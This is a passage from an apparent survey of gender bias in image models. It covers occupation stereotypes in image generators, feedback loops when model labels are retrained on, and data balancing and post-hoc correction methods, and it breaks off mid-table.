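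Adding the word "beautiful" to the prompt never raised the share of men, for any model or occupation tested. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, it lowered the share of men among paramedics from 79% to 21%.

Vandewiele and colleagues also conclude that "corporate" favours men, but their results are less clear here. The word raised men's share of the surgeons drawn by FLUX.1 from 17% to 67%, but lowered their share of HiDream's hospital directors from 72% to 25%. It also lowered their share in all four non-nursing roles in Stable Diffusion XL.

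Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, compared two kinds of prompt for each occupation in Midjourney, a commercial image generator. One named the job, as in "portrait of a doctor", and the other described it, as in "someone who helps people in hospital". Neither specified a gender. Of 134 pictures covering 67 occupations, 73.9% showed men. The share was 82.1% for prompts that named the job and 65.7% for prompts that described it.

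The worker's gender changed between the two prompts for 15 occupations, and in 13 of them the job title produced a man and the description produced a woman. Descriptions may weaken the association with a stereotyped title or avoid a masculine word such as "actor", but they can also change what the user is asking for. "Someone who helps people in hospital" describes a nurse at least as well as a doctor, so getting more women from that prompt wouldn't necessarily mean the model was less biased about doctors.

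The set has only one picture for each occupation and wording. If Midjourney drew women for 30% of doctors, a single picture would have a 70% chance of showing a man. The test can therefore support a claim about the overall gender lean, but not about the share of women in a particular occupation. When the prompts named the job, the pictures showed women for only 11 of the 67 occupations, including nurse, dental hygienist and hairdresser.

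The method of labelling gender can change the result more than wording does. Gupta and Brown found that 40% of the nurses drawn by Stable Diffusion XL were men, while Vandewiele and colleagues found none in 500 pictures from the same model. The two studies used different prompts and picture sizes, but Gupta and Brown also relied on automatic gender labels from the program DeepFace. They compared its labels with a person's on only 50 pictures, drawn from all models and occupations. The labels agreed on 48, but the error rate on nurses could be much higher.

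Conflicting results for nurses are another reason to suspect the labels. Gupta and Brown report that 35% of the nurses generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 were men, but Seshadri and colleagues found only women with the closely related version 1.4, across four prompts. The finding that men were a majority (57.6%) in pictures of traditionally female occupations therefore needs to be checked by hand before it can count as evidence of a male default.

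Comparisons between model versions are probably more reliable, if DeepFace makes similar errors on each. Across 20 occupations, the share of pictures labelled as men didn't fall steadily with newer versions. It was 77% for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, 81% for XL and 70% for 3 Medium.

### Comparing pictures with the workforce

Whether Midjourney's 73.9% is a skew relative to the workforce depends on which occupations are on the list. A model that matched the workforce exactly would still produce mostly men if most of the listed jobs were male-dominated.

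Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, used German labour statistics as their baseline and found less gender bias than studies based on US figures. They generated 21,140 pictures of people in 151 occupations with five models, using English and German prompts. Three models showed mostly men, DALL-E 3 showed about equal numbers of women and men, and FLUX.1 showed somewhat more women. Overall, they found no increase in gender bias over the German statistics. In technical occupations, every model except Playground v2.5 showed a smaller share of men than the statistics did.

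This comparison is rather coarse because the statistics cover broad sectors, which the researchers could only roughly match to the 151 occupations. A generator that draws all nurses as women and all surgeons as men could reproduce the overall share of women in healthcare while showing an extreme stereotype of both jobs. Averaging over models can also hide a skew, since a model that draws too many women can offset one that draws too many men.

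The language of the prompt also affects how often models show women and men. German job titles usually have a masculine and a feminine form, and the masculine form can also refer to people in general. When prompts used the masculine form, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated men more than 80% of the time. But across all the prompts, women made up 30% of construction workers in German and 14% in English. The German set included prompts with the feminine form, which may explain much of this difference.

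As with chief executives, the workforce figure can depend on who is counted. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown combined two categories in the US statistics, janitors (29% women) and housekeeping cleaners (89%), into an average of 46%. Women made up 8% to 20% of the cleaners in images from the four Stable Diffusion versions. These shares are below all three workforce figures, by 9 to 81 percentage points depending on the figure and the model.

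### Commercial systems and attempts to adjust them

Commercial image generators also differ in which gender they show more often when the prompt doesn't specify one. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) used prompts such as "a person, photorealistic" to generate 1,600 pictures each with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available in January 2026. Gemini produced more women than men, and GPT Image did the opposite. The prompts named no occupations, so the results don't show how either system draws nurses or doctors.

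Gupta and Brown tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-image-1, on five occupations. DeepFace labelled 35% of the model's nurses as men, but there were only 20 pictures of nurses, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The doubts about the automatic labels also apply here.

Users can ask for more variety, but the result is hard to control. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared ordinary prompts with prompts meant to make the output more diverse. With the diversity prompts, DALL-E 3 drew only women as chief executives and software engineers, and Grok-2 often did the same for those jobs and for teachers. Gemini's image model responded in a more balanced way, drawing more female software engineers and fewer female nurses. Prompts that only add women can correct a male skew among executives, but not the absence of men in images of nurses.

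Developers can make such changes without the user noticing. DALL-E 3 automatically rewrites each prompt before generating a picture, adding detail and translating German requests into English. It was also the most gender-balanced of the five models in the German study. Klassert and colleagues link the rewriting to how well pictures match the prompt, but they didn't test whether it affects gender. The balance could come from the rewriting, the training data or both. Comparing the same generator with and without rewriting would help show how much the rewriting contributes.

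The best-known case of overcorrection involved race more than gender. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after it had depicted German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

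## What happens when model labels become training data

Some of what models produce ends up online, where developers collect training data for later models. Taori and Hashimoto call this data feedback. Their example is a photo tagger that labels female doctors as nurses. When the developer next collects tagged photos from the web, the tagger's wrong tags look just like the ones people wrote.

They simulate the process in rounds:

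1. Train a first model on a set of pictures with human labels.
2. Collect *m* new pictures with human labels and *k* new pictures that the latest model has labelled.
3. Add both groups to the dataset, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the larger dataset, then return to step 2.

In the thought experiment with two nurses for every doctor, the tagger labels every woman in scrubs a nurse. If it supplies half of the new labels, 83% of them are "nurse", compared with 67% of the human labels. If it supplies 80%, the figure is 93%. The data get worse even though the tagger's output does not, since it already labeled all of the women nurses. A later developer who sampled the data to preserve its ratio of nurses to doctors would preserve the wrong ratio.

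### A bound on total amplification

Taori and Hashimoto proved that human labels can keep the drift within a fixed limit, however many rounds there are:

$$\left|B_{\text{human}} - B_t\right| \le \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

*B*<sub>human</sub> is the share being measured, such as the share of women among cooks, in the human labels. *B*<sub>t</sub> is the same share in the labels produced by the round-*t* model, averaged over repeated runs. The initial calibration error δ is the largest possible difference between a model's share and the share in its training data when the dataset is at its starting size. The fraction (*m* + *k*)/*m* is the number of new labels divided by the number of new human labels. It is 2 if people supply half of the new labels and 5 if they supply a fifth.

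A short calculation shows where the fraction comes from. Suppose the training data have drifted *b* points away from the human labels. A model trained on them adds at most δ, so its labels are off by up to *b* + δ, while the new human labels are off by nothing. The drift stops growing when each new batch is, on average, as far off as the data already collected:

$$\frac{k}{m+k}\,(b+\delta) = b \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = \frac{k}{m}\,\delta$$

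The model's own labels are then off by *b* + δ, which equals (*m* + *k*)/*m* times δ. If people stop supplying labels, *m* is zero and there is no longer a bound.

The proof assumes that δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows. In practice, Taori and Hashimoto estimate δ from the first model's error. This estimate can be too low, because the definition of δ covers every possible mix of labels and the first model is trained on only one.

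### Repeated training on imSitu

In the imSitu activities that lean female, the first model that Taori and Hashimoto trained predicted women 90% of the time, compared with 70% of the labels. This puts δ at 20 points:

| New labels from the model | (*m* + *k*)/*m* | Bound on amplification | Share of women it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 40 points | up to 110% |
| 80% | 5 | 100 points | up to 170% |

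A share can't exceed 100%, so the bound doesn't rule anything out. A more detailed version of the formula, which accounts for the number of rounds, gives about 31 and 41 points after 16 rounds. Both are still more than the 30 points between 70% and 100%.

In the experiment, the first model had already raised the share of women from 70% to 90% before any feedback. After 16 rounds, women made up 95% of the predictions when the model supplied half of the new labels, and 97% when it supplied 80%. Feedback therefore added 5 to 7 points, much less than the first model had, but it cut the share of men predicted in these activities by at least half, from 10% to 5% or 3%.

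People supplied 2,500 labels per round in one setting and 1,000 in the other, but the final shares differed by only 2 points, so the extra human labels helped surprisingly little. The published results don't include a run in which people supplied all the new labels, so they don't show the effect of the larger dataset alone. More data should normally reduce the model's error, so feedback is the likelier cause of the increase.

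In activities that leaned male, the predictions leaned further male. Where women had 20% to 40% of the labels, they had less than 10% of the predictions. Shifts toward men in some activities and toward women in others can cancel out in the total, so a developer who tracked only the overall share of women could miss both.

Taori and Hashimoto's paper gives a starting set of 20,000 pictures in its 2022 version and 50,000 in its 2023 version. The smaller number is probably right, because starting with 50,000 and adding 5,000 per round would require 130,000 pictures by round 16, and imSitu has only 126,102.

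### Why the CIFAR test was more stable

Taori and Hashimoto ran the same procedure on 5 million artificial pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. They made half of the pictures dogs, so dogs were nine times as common as any other class, and tracked how often the model predicted "dog". Over 90 rounds, the dataset grew from 50,000 to 500,000 pictures. The share of "dog" predictions rose by 0.3 percentage points when the model supplied half of the new labels, and by 0.8 points when it supplied 80%.

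Accuracy improved as well, by 2.4 and 1.6 points, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have considered the retraining a success. In a variant that started with 20,000 pictures and used equal numbers of human and model labels, the bias fell over time. The larger dataset apparently reduced the model's errors faster than the model's labels added new ones.

Taori and Hashimoto attribute the stability to the way some classifiers reproduce the mix of labels in their training data. But the CIFAR pictures were also much easier to classify than the imSitu ones. The CIFAR network classified about 94% of images correctly on the original dataset, so it had few doubtful images to label as dogs, while the imSitu model often got even the activity wrong. The two tests also used different networks, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

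Their text experiment better isolates the effect of sampling. They repeatedly trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to complete sentences, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive output. One version chose words at random from the more likely options, while the other used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with random sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

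The increase under beam search exceeded the bound that Taori and Hashimoto calculated from the first model's error. A bound based on this estimate is therefore a useful guide but isn't guaranteed to hold, and the same caution applies to the imSitu figures.

### Human labels, corrections and filters

The procedure assumes that people keep labelling new pictures as they did at the start. If the world changes, training on the model's own labels can keep it from learning the change. Suppose that the share of women in scrubs who are nurses falls to 40%, and that people label these women correctly. If half of the new labels come from a tagger that labels all of them "nurse", 70% of the new labels will be "nurse". A tagger that picks the most common label will therefore still label all of them "nurse" after retraining.

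Taori and Hashimoto also acknowledge that the proportion of model labels may rise quickly as a product spreads, and that people choose which outputs to post. In the thought experiment, if users corrected half of the wrong tags, the tagged photos would be 83% nurses instead of 100%. But selection could increase the bias if people who post generated pictures prefer stereotypical ones, as participants in Kay and colleagues' study did.

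Developers can try to keep model outputs out of the training data. Taori and Hashimoto point to Google researchers who watermarked machine translations to recognise them later. Watermarking works only if the watermarks survive editing and other companies' models add watermarks that the developer can detect.

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, tested a harsher process in which each classifier was trained only on labels from the previous one. On coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 points over 40 generations. On FairFace, a dataset of faces balanced by race and gender, a gender classifier fell from 57% accuracy to chance within ten generations. The first classifier was already weak, partly because the images came from a poor generator.

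The decline barely showed in the new data. When Wyllie and colleagues tested each digit classifier against labels from its predecessor, it appeared to be nearly 100% accurate and to treat both groups equally. A developer who tests a photo tagger on recently collected tags could miss a similar decline. A fixed test set with reliable human labels would avoid this problem.

### Training on generated pictures

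Taori and Hashimoto keep the pictures fixed and change only the labels, which is reasonable for a photo tagger because a tagger probably has little effect on which photos people take. But an image generator also changes who appears in the pictures.

Training on a generator's pictures can reverse the original skew instead of strengthening it. If a developer mixed equal numbers of the training and generated pictures from Seshadri and colleagues' study, the share of women among nurses would rise from 89% to 94%. But among surgeons, using the pictures generated of them "at work", it would rise from 30% to 56%, turning a male majority into a female one in a single round.

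The change in each round also depends on the generator. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) tested several generators on CelebA, in which 58% of the faces are labelled female. The basic model's output roughly matched that share, while deeper models exaggerated the majority. Even a modest exaggeration could add up. If each new model trained only on the previous model's output and raised the odds of producing a female face by 20%, the share would go from 58% to about 90% in ten rounds. This calculation is only an illustration, because the error can change with the generator's settings, as Roos and colleagues found.

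Wyllie and colleagues trained a chain of generators in which each learned from its predecessor's pictures. On CelebA, one gender, which they call the minoritized group, eventually fell to 0% of the generated faces. But on FairFace, the balance of women and men remained even though the pictures deteriorated badly.

The CelebA result is also hard to apply to current generators. The pictures became useless for training a classifier within five generations, and the gender labels came from another classifier, which may be unreliable on such distorted faces. Each generator in the chain learned only from generated pictures, and in other tests Wyllie and colleagues found that mixing in real pictures greatly slowed the decline.

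Mixing real pictures with generated ones doesn't always prevent damage. Bohacek and Farid (2023), in *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, retrained Stable Diffusion five times on sets of 900 faces. The output became highly distorted even when only 3.3% of the faces in each set were generated. Removing the worst pictures before each round didn't help, and later training on real faces only partly repaired the model. The experiment doesn't measure gender skew, because the researchers asked for equal numbers of women and men in every round. The small sets may also exaggerate the danger for models trained on billions of pictures.

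Filtering could also introduce skew. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, built a training loop that discards generated pictures when models are uncertain about them. The effects on bias varied, but the study grouped images by digit colour and object type, not by gender. With pictures of hospital staff, a similar filter might discard male nurses because the previous classifier labelled them with low confidence.

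### Replacing real pictures with generated ones

*Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* more closely simulates how web data might change. The researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate images from the captions in COCO and in a web dataset of 2.8 million image-caption pairs. They then replaced between 20% and 100% of the real images with generated ones and trained new models on the resulting datasets.

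For two captioning models trained on COCO, the table gives the percentage of captions with the wrong gender and Hirota and colleagues' measure of how much more the other words reveal about gender than human captions do:

| Generated pictures | ClipCap: wrong gender | ClipCap: other words | Transformer: wrong gender | Transformer: other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 3.6 | 11.0% | 3.6 |
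| 20% | 4.7% | 3.8 | 12.1% | 7.6 |
| 40% | 4.8% | 5.1 | 14.6% | 6.1 |
| 60% | 4.5% | 3.9 | 10.7% | 5.3 |
| 80% | 4.6% | 4.1 | 11.1% | 3.9 |
| 100% | 4.1% | 3.5 | 13.2% | 2.2 |

Neither measure rises steadily with the share of generated pictures. ClipCap made slightly fewer gender errors as the share rose. In a separate test on the web dataset, a version of CLIP showed a smaller gap between women and men in how well it found the right picture for a caption. The researchers suggest that Stable Diffusion's blurry faces may have given the new models fewer gender cues to learn from. If so, the benefit could disappear with better generators.

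Using existing captions as prompts probably also limited the skew, as it did in Seshadri and colleagues' study. The experiment replaced the pictures only once, so it can't show whether small changes build up over several rounds.

None of these image experiments tracks the share of women among generated nurses or doctors across training rounds. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tracks gender gaps by profession as language models train repeatedly on synthetic data. An equivalent test for images would need short, gender-neutral prompts, a fixed supply of real pictures, and people to check the gender labels in every round.

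Comparing successive public models gives only indirect evidence about feedback. Gupta and Brown found no steady trend across Stable Diffusion versions, but this doesn't rule out feedback, because the developers also changed the training data and model design between versions.

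## What balancing the data changes

If uneven numbers of women and men in the training pictures cause a model's gender bias, a model trained on equal numbers should not have that bias. Researchers have run this test several times, and the results depend on what they balance.

### Three meanings of balance

The simplest kind of balance is equal numbers of women and men across the whole dataset. A stricter kind is the same share of women in every occupation. The strictest also requires women and men in the same occupation to appear with the same clothes, objects, poses and backgrounds.

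The invented set of 400 pictures shows how far apart the first two can be. A developer could get equal totals by dropping 200 of the 300 women at random, or equal shares by keeping as many women as men in each occupation:

| | Female nurses | Male nurses | Female doctors | Male doctors | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 200 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 8 |
| Equal totals | 67 | 20 | 33 | 80 | 8 |
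| Equal shares in each occupation | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 1 |

Equal totals leave the association between gender and occupation as strong as before, and women's share of the doctors drops from 56% to 29%.

Equal gender shares in each occupation remove the association between gender and occupation, but they don't help a model classify pictures that leave the person's occupation unclear. In the balanced data, doctors outnumber nurses four to one among both women and men, so a model that sees only scrubs and gives the majority label will call every nurse a doctor, whatever their gender.

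A developer can also equalise the shares without discarding pictures, by making some count for more than others in training. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, give the weight for each combination of gender and occupation:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{P(\text{gender}) \times P(\text{occupation})}{P(\text{gender and occupation})}$$

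If each male nurse in the original 400 pictures counted 2.75 times and each male doctor 0.56 times, women would make up 75% of both the nurses and the doctors, the same as their share of the whole set.

### Balanced labels in COCO and imSitu

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tested equal shares of women and men on real photographs. The older amplification measures are always zero on such data, so they measured leakage, which is how well a separate network can guess a person's gender from a picture's labels. Dataset leakage uses labels assigned by people, such as "fork" and "oven", while model leakage uses the trained model's output for those objects or activities. Both are percentages of correct guesses on equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would score 50%.

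Random mistakes in the labels make gender harder to guess. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues added random errors to the human labels until these were as inaccurate as the model's. Amplification is the remaining difference:

$$\Delta = \lambda_{\text{model}}(a) - \lambda_{\text{data}}(a)$$

Here λ is leakage and *a* is accuracy, measured by the F1 score. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the model finds.

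To balance the data, they removed pictures until each object or activity appeared about equally often with women and men. The models predicted only objects or activities, not gender:

| Training data | Pictures | Dataset leakage | Same, with added errors | Model leakage | Amplification (points) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 42.9 |
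| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 | 33.9 |

After balancing, gender could barely be predicted from the human labels, but it could still be predicted from the models' output. Model leakage fell by 7 points on COCO but by only 2 on imSitu, and amplification did not fall on either dataset. Partial balancing had even less effect. When Wang and colleagues allowed up to twice as many pictures of one gender as of the other for each imSitu activity, even dataset leakage stayed at 68%.

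The amplification figures are probably somewhat too high. The network that guessed gender received the model's numerical score for every label but only a yes or no for each human label, and scores carry more information. Leakage can also occur without any wrong labels, since a model can name every object correctly and still produce scores that differ between women and men.

Wang and colleagues think the models rely on things nobody labelled, like the hairnets in the earlier example. Children in the cooking pictures could have the same effect if they appear more often with women across the whole dataset.

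### Removing gender information from the network

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the gender information inside the model. They added a second network, a critic, that tries to guess gender from the numbers in one of the main network's layers. The main network learns to do its own task while making the critic fail:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{critic}}$$

In this formula, λ sets how much the critic's failure counts. The method, called adversarial training, worked best on the last convolutional layer:

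| Method | COCO: amplification | COCO: F1 | imSitu: amplification | imSitu: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 53.8 | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| Black box over each person | 5.3 | 41.8 | 10.1 | 22.8 |
| Adversarial training | 4.6 | 52.5 | 6.6 | 37.9 |
| Adversarial training on balanced data | 2.5 | 39.0 | 4.6 | 30.4 |

Adversarial training cut amplification by more than half on COCO and by about two thirds on imSitu, while lowering F1 by 1 to 2 points. Adding balanced data reduced amplification further but lowered F1 by another 14 points on COCO and 7 on imSitu, mainly because balancing left fewer pictures to learn from. A better guessing network might find gender information that this one missed, so the true leakage could be higher in every row.

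### Gender cues in the rest of the picture

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, looked for the unlabelled differences directly. They hid or removed parts of the COCO pictures, then trained a network to predict perceived gender from what was left. They report the AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher "female" score to a random picture of a woman than to a random picture of a man. Chance is 50%:

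| What the network received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4% |
| Picture with the person's silhouette blanked out | 79.6% |
| List of the labelled objects | 75.4% |
| White silhouette on a black background | 74.8% |
| Picture with a box covering the person | 70.8% |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| Average amounts of red, green and blue | 58.0% |

The average colour probably helps predict gender because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women are in close-ups. Women fill 18% of the picture on average and men 13%. The results were similar when Meister and colleagues used equal numbers of women and men. A network trained on COCO pictures with boxes covering the people also predicted gender better than chance on Open Images, so these cues are not limited to one dataset.

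Meister and colleagues conclude that removing all gender cues is largely infeasible. A handbag, for example, is a gender cue but also an object that the model has to recognise. When Meister and colleagues used the adversarial method to erase parts of the pictures themselves, it removed a fifth of the background. Background made up 77% of the erased pixels, but it also fills most of a typical picture, so that share doesn't show that the method targeted it.

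Meister and colleagues show that a network can learn these cues if its task is to predict gender, but they don't claim that a model trained to recognise activities uses them. Their results make Wang and colleagues' explanation plausible but don't prove it.

### What the tests show about cause

The experiments on COCO and imSitu show that unequal counts are not the only source of a model's gender associations. The associations could still come from the data, because the balanced pictures of women and men differed in other ways. The networks were also pretrained on another dataset, ImageNet, and could have learned associations from it.

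Artificial pictures allow a cleaner test. Schrouff and colleagues trained networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, with a strip of red or blue noise across the top of each picture. They first linked the colour strongly to the digit, then balanced the data, and tested both networks on pictures with no such link. Two further versions made balancing harder:

| Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
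|---|---|---|
| Colour linked to the digit | 72% | 38% |
| Balanced | 88% | 84% |
| Balanced, with a second cue still linked to the digit | 65% | 56% |
| Balanced, with the colour depending partly on the digit itself | 67% | 0% |

Balancing nearly eliminated the problem when the colour was the only misleading cue and was separate from the digit. This is good evidence that uneven numbers can cause bias. The third version also had a green cross whose position was linked to the digit, and balancing the original factor did not remove that link. Photographs of nurses and doctors are more like the harder versions, because gender is correlated with clothing, pose and setting, and some of these are also evidence of the job.

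*Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (Hirota, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the strictest kind of balance with COCO photographs. The researchers used an image generator to replace the main person in each training picture with a woman in one copy and a man in another, leaving the rest of the scene alone. They generated 30 versions per gender and kept the one that best matched the prompt and preserved the original objects and colours.

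Training one standard network on people painted by a generator reduced its excess leakage from 13.4 to 7.5 points, with almost no loss of accuracy. Simply repeating the rarer combinations of gender and object reduced it to 9.7 points. When the people in the test photographs were covered, the original network predicted one gender 6.3 times as often as the other, compared with 1.1 times for the network trained on painted people. This is strong evidence that the surroundings had influenced the original network's gender predictions. It's less clear why some leakage remained, though one possible reason is that the generator painted women and men in stereotypical clothes.

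The researchers also tried keeping the real photographs and adding only a painted person of the other gender to each scene. Most of the real people were men, so most of the painted ones were women, and the models began to associate traces of the image generator with women. To check this, the researchers repainted a random body part in each test photograph without changing the person's gender. One network predicted 3.2 men for every woman on the original photographs and 0.6 on the repainted ones, although the true ratio was 2.3 in both sets. Networks trained only on painted people hardly changed their predictions.

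Similar editing can make a fairer test set. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, changed only the faces in photographs of workers in six occupations. If a model's answer changes between two versions of the same photograph, the clothes and background can't be the reason.

### Balancing web-scale data

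Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs, to test balancing at a larger scale. They distinguish representation bias, a general lean towards one gender, from association bias, a link between gender and occupation. For example, a model that matches pictures of cars with "man" instead of "woman" has representation bias. Their algorithm used gender and occupation labels inferred from the images and texts, and dropped about 10% of the pairs to reduce both biases in the data.

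Representation bias and association bias also fell in the models, but at different speeds. Using balanced data for only the last 10% of training greatly reduced representation bias. Association bias depended on the share of training that used balanced data, whether that data came early or late. Brief extra training on balanced pictures is therefore unlikely to undo much of a model's association between nurses and women.

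Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried to balance indirect cues. CLIP might link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere. The researchers therefore removed correlations between gender and a list of things such as computers and briefcases. This reduced representation bias further, but association bias was higher than with the simpler balancing. The algorithm probably couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once, which suggests that the strictest balance is hard to approach by selecting pictures.

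They then trained SigLIP, a variant of CLIP, on 10 billion examples. In the test, the model saw one picture of a woman and one of a man and had to pick, for example, the nurse. The figures are the gap between how often it picked each gender, for the occupation with the largest gap:

| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace (another face dataset) | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
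| Open Images with MIAP labels | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

A gap of 30 points means the model picked one gender 65% of the time and the other 35%. After balancing, 72% to 88% of the original gap remained. Errors in the automatic labels may have left some of the skew in the data. This version also balanced the indirect cues. Doing so had made association bias worse in the smaller models, so balancing only gender and occupation might have worked better.

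Balancing removed many pictures of people, which made the smaller models better at classifying objects and worse at matching photographs with captions. SigLIP, trained on better-filtered data, improved slightly at both tasks.

Google's later model uses the same balancing method. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports a representation bias of 7.3% for it, compared with 35.5% for a SigLIP model of the same size. These figures measure the general lean towards men, not the association between gender and occupation. The developers also made other changes, including to the mix of languages, so balancing may not account for the whole difference. More data alone doesn't seem to help. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), going from 10 billion to 100 billion examples reduced neither the general lean nor the association between gender and occupation.

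Image generators make it easy to build a dataset with equal numbers of women and men. Kamali and colleagues released Midjourney portraits of one woman and one man in each of 64 occupations, although the same generator had produced mostly men when the prompt didn't specify a gender. Howard and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on sets of generated images that show the same worker with different genders and races. This reduced the skew, even for occupations that weren't in the training images.

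The improvement was modest on the real photographs in *VisoGender*. The skew score, based on the logarithm of a gender's share of the top search results divided by its intended share, fell from 0.269 to 0.219. If the intended share is half, that is like one gender's share falling from 65% to 62%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.3% to 55.4%. Howard and colleagues call this loss minor, but it is large for a 3-point change in gender share. They had not tuned the training to limit the loss, and suggest that adding real pictures might help.

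### Correcting the labels after training

A developer can also leave the data and the model alone and adjust the output. Zhao and colleagues proposed such a method along with their measure of amplification. For cooking in imSitu, it works as follows:

1. Calculate men's share of the cooks in the training data, which is 33%.
2. Allow a margin of 5 points on either side, so that men's share of the predicted cooks should be between 28% and 38%.
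3. Let the model label a whole batch of new pictures, and count the women and men among the predicted cooks.
4. If men's share is too low, raise the score for "man" as the cook and lower the score for "woman" by fixed amounts in every picture. If it is too high, do the reverse.
5. Label the batch again with the new scores, and repeat until every activity is within its range or 100 rounds have passed.

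In mathematical terms, each limit has a multiplier λ that grows while the predictions violate it. When men's share of the cooks is below 28%, the adjusted scores are:

$$s'_{\text{man}} = s_{\text{man}} + 0.72\lambda, \qquad s'_{\text{woman}} = s_{\text{woman}} - 0.28\lambda$$

The difference between the two scores shifts by λ. This changes the label from "woman" to "man" in the least certain cases, where "woman" was ahead by less than λ, provided the model still predicts cooking as the activity.

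On the imSitu test set, average amplification fell from 0.042 to 0.025, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 24.14% to 24.01%. The number of activities outside their permitted range fell from 149 to 102, out of 212. Men's share of the predicted cooks on the development set rose only from 16% to 20%, well below the 28% minimum. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of the bias comes from the pictures themselves, and that applying the same adjustment to every picture can't remove it.

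Even if the method worked perfectly, it would only restore the gender ratio in the training data, so about two thirds of the predicted cooks would still be women. It also assumes that the new pictures have the same ratio as the training data. If they don't, it can change correct labels to wrong ones. And because it works on a whole batch, the label on one person's photo can depend on which other photos are in the batch.

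Balancing the data changes how often "man" and "woman" appear but leaves gender information in the other labels. When Wang and colleagues applied it to a COCO model that predicted both objects and gender, bias amplification, measured by leakage, rose slightly from 12.9 to 13.2 points. Adversarial training reduced it to 4.8.

The correction by Jia and colleagues, described earlier, changes the model's probabilities just enough to restore the training data's gender shares. It reduced the number of activities outside the 5-point margin from 109 to 5, but left most of the amplification in the top predictions.

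Correction without retraining matters most for models that a developer can't retrain. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) points out that rebalancing and fine-tuning require access to the training data or the model's parameters, which closed image generators don't offer. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) describes a method for vision-language models that adjusts the model's internal representation of the picture while the model answers. The method reduced occupation-related gender bias by an average of 61% on one benchmark, a much larger reduction than balancing achieved for SigLIP, though the two tests measure different things. An ordinary user of a closed system couldn't apply the method, because it needs access to that internal representation.

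### Answering "healthcare worker"

If a picture doesn't show whether someone is a nurse or a doctor, a program could tag the person "healthcare worker". The program wouldn't need retraining, because the probability of the broad tag is the sum of the probabilities of the specific ones. If it assigns a woman in scrubs a two-thirds probability of "nurse" and a one-third probability of "doctor", the probability of "healthcare worker" is 1.

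Whether the broad tag is better depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct specific tag is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and the broad tag is worth *u*. The broad tag is the better choice when the probability *p* of the likeliest occupation satisfies:

$$p < \frac{u + c}{1 + c}$$

With *u* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the program should name an occupation only if its probability is at least 75%, so the woman in scrubs gets the broad tag. If mistakes carry no penalty, the threshold drops to 50% and the program tags her as a nurse. The rule works only if the probabilities are reliable. An overconfident model, like the overfitted one that Jia and colleagues observed, would name an occupation too often.

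Alabdulmohsin and colleagues instead cite the principle of indifference, under which a model should give "man" and "woman" equal probability if a picture contains no relevant evidence. That makes sense for a photograph of a car. For occupations, the same principle would give "nurse" and "doctor" 50% each, which is less accurate than two thirds and one third if nurses are twice as common as doctors. The broad tag avoids having to choose between the two.

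Vision-language models can leave out gender by writing "person". Xiang and colleagues found that replacing the real example photographs in a prompt with generated ones made most models mention gender less often in their captions. The gap in errors between women and men also shrank among the captions that still mentioned gender, so the improvement wasn't only due to leaving it out. But a model that gives a neutral answer may still associate an occupation with a gender. Most of the models that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested described faceless workers without mentioning gender, then usually answered "male" when asked to guess the worker's gender.

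Broad tags can also make the remaining specific tags more stereotyped. In the earlier example with stethoscopes, a program with a 75% threshold would give these tags:

| | Nurses | Doctors | Probability of the likelier job | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a stethoscope | 60 | 80 | 57% | Healthcare worker |
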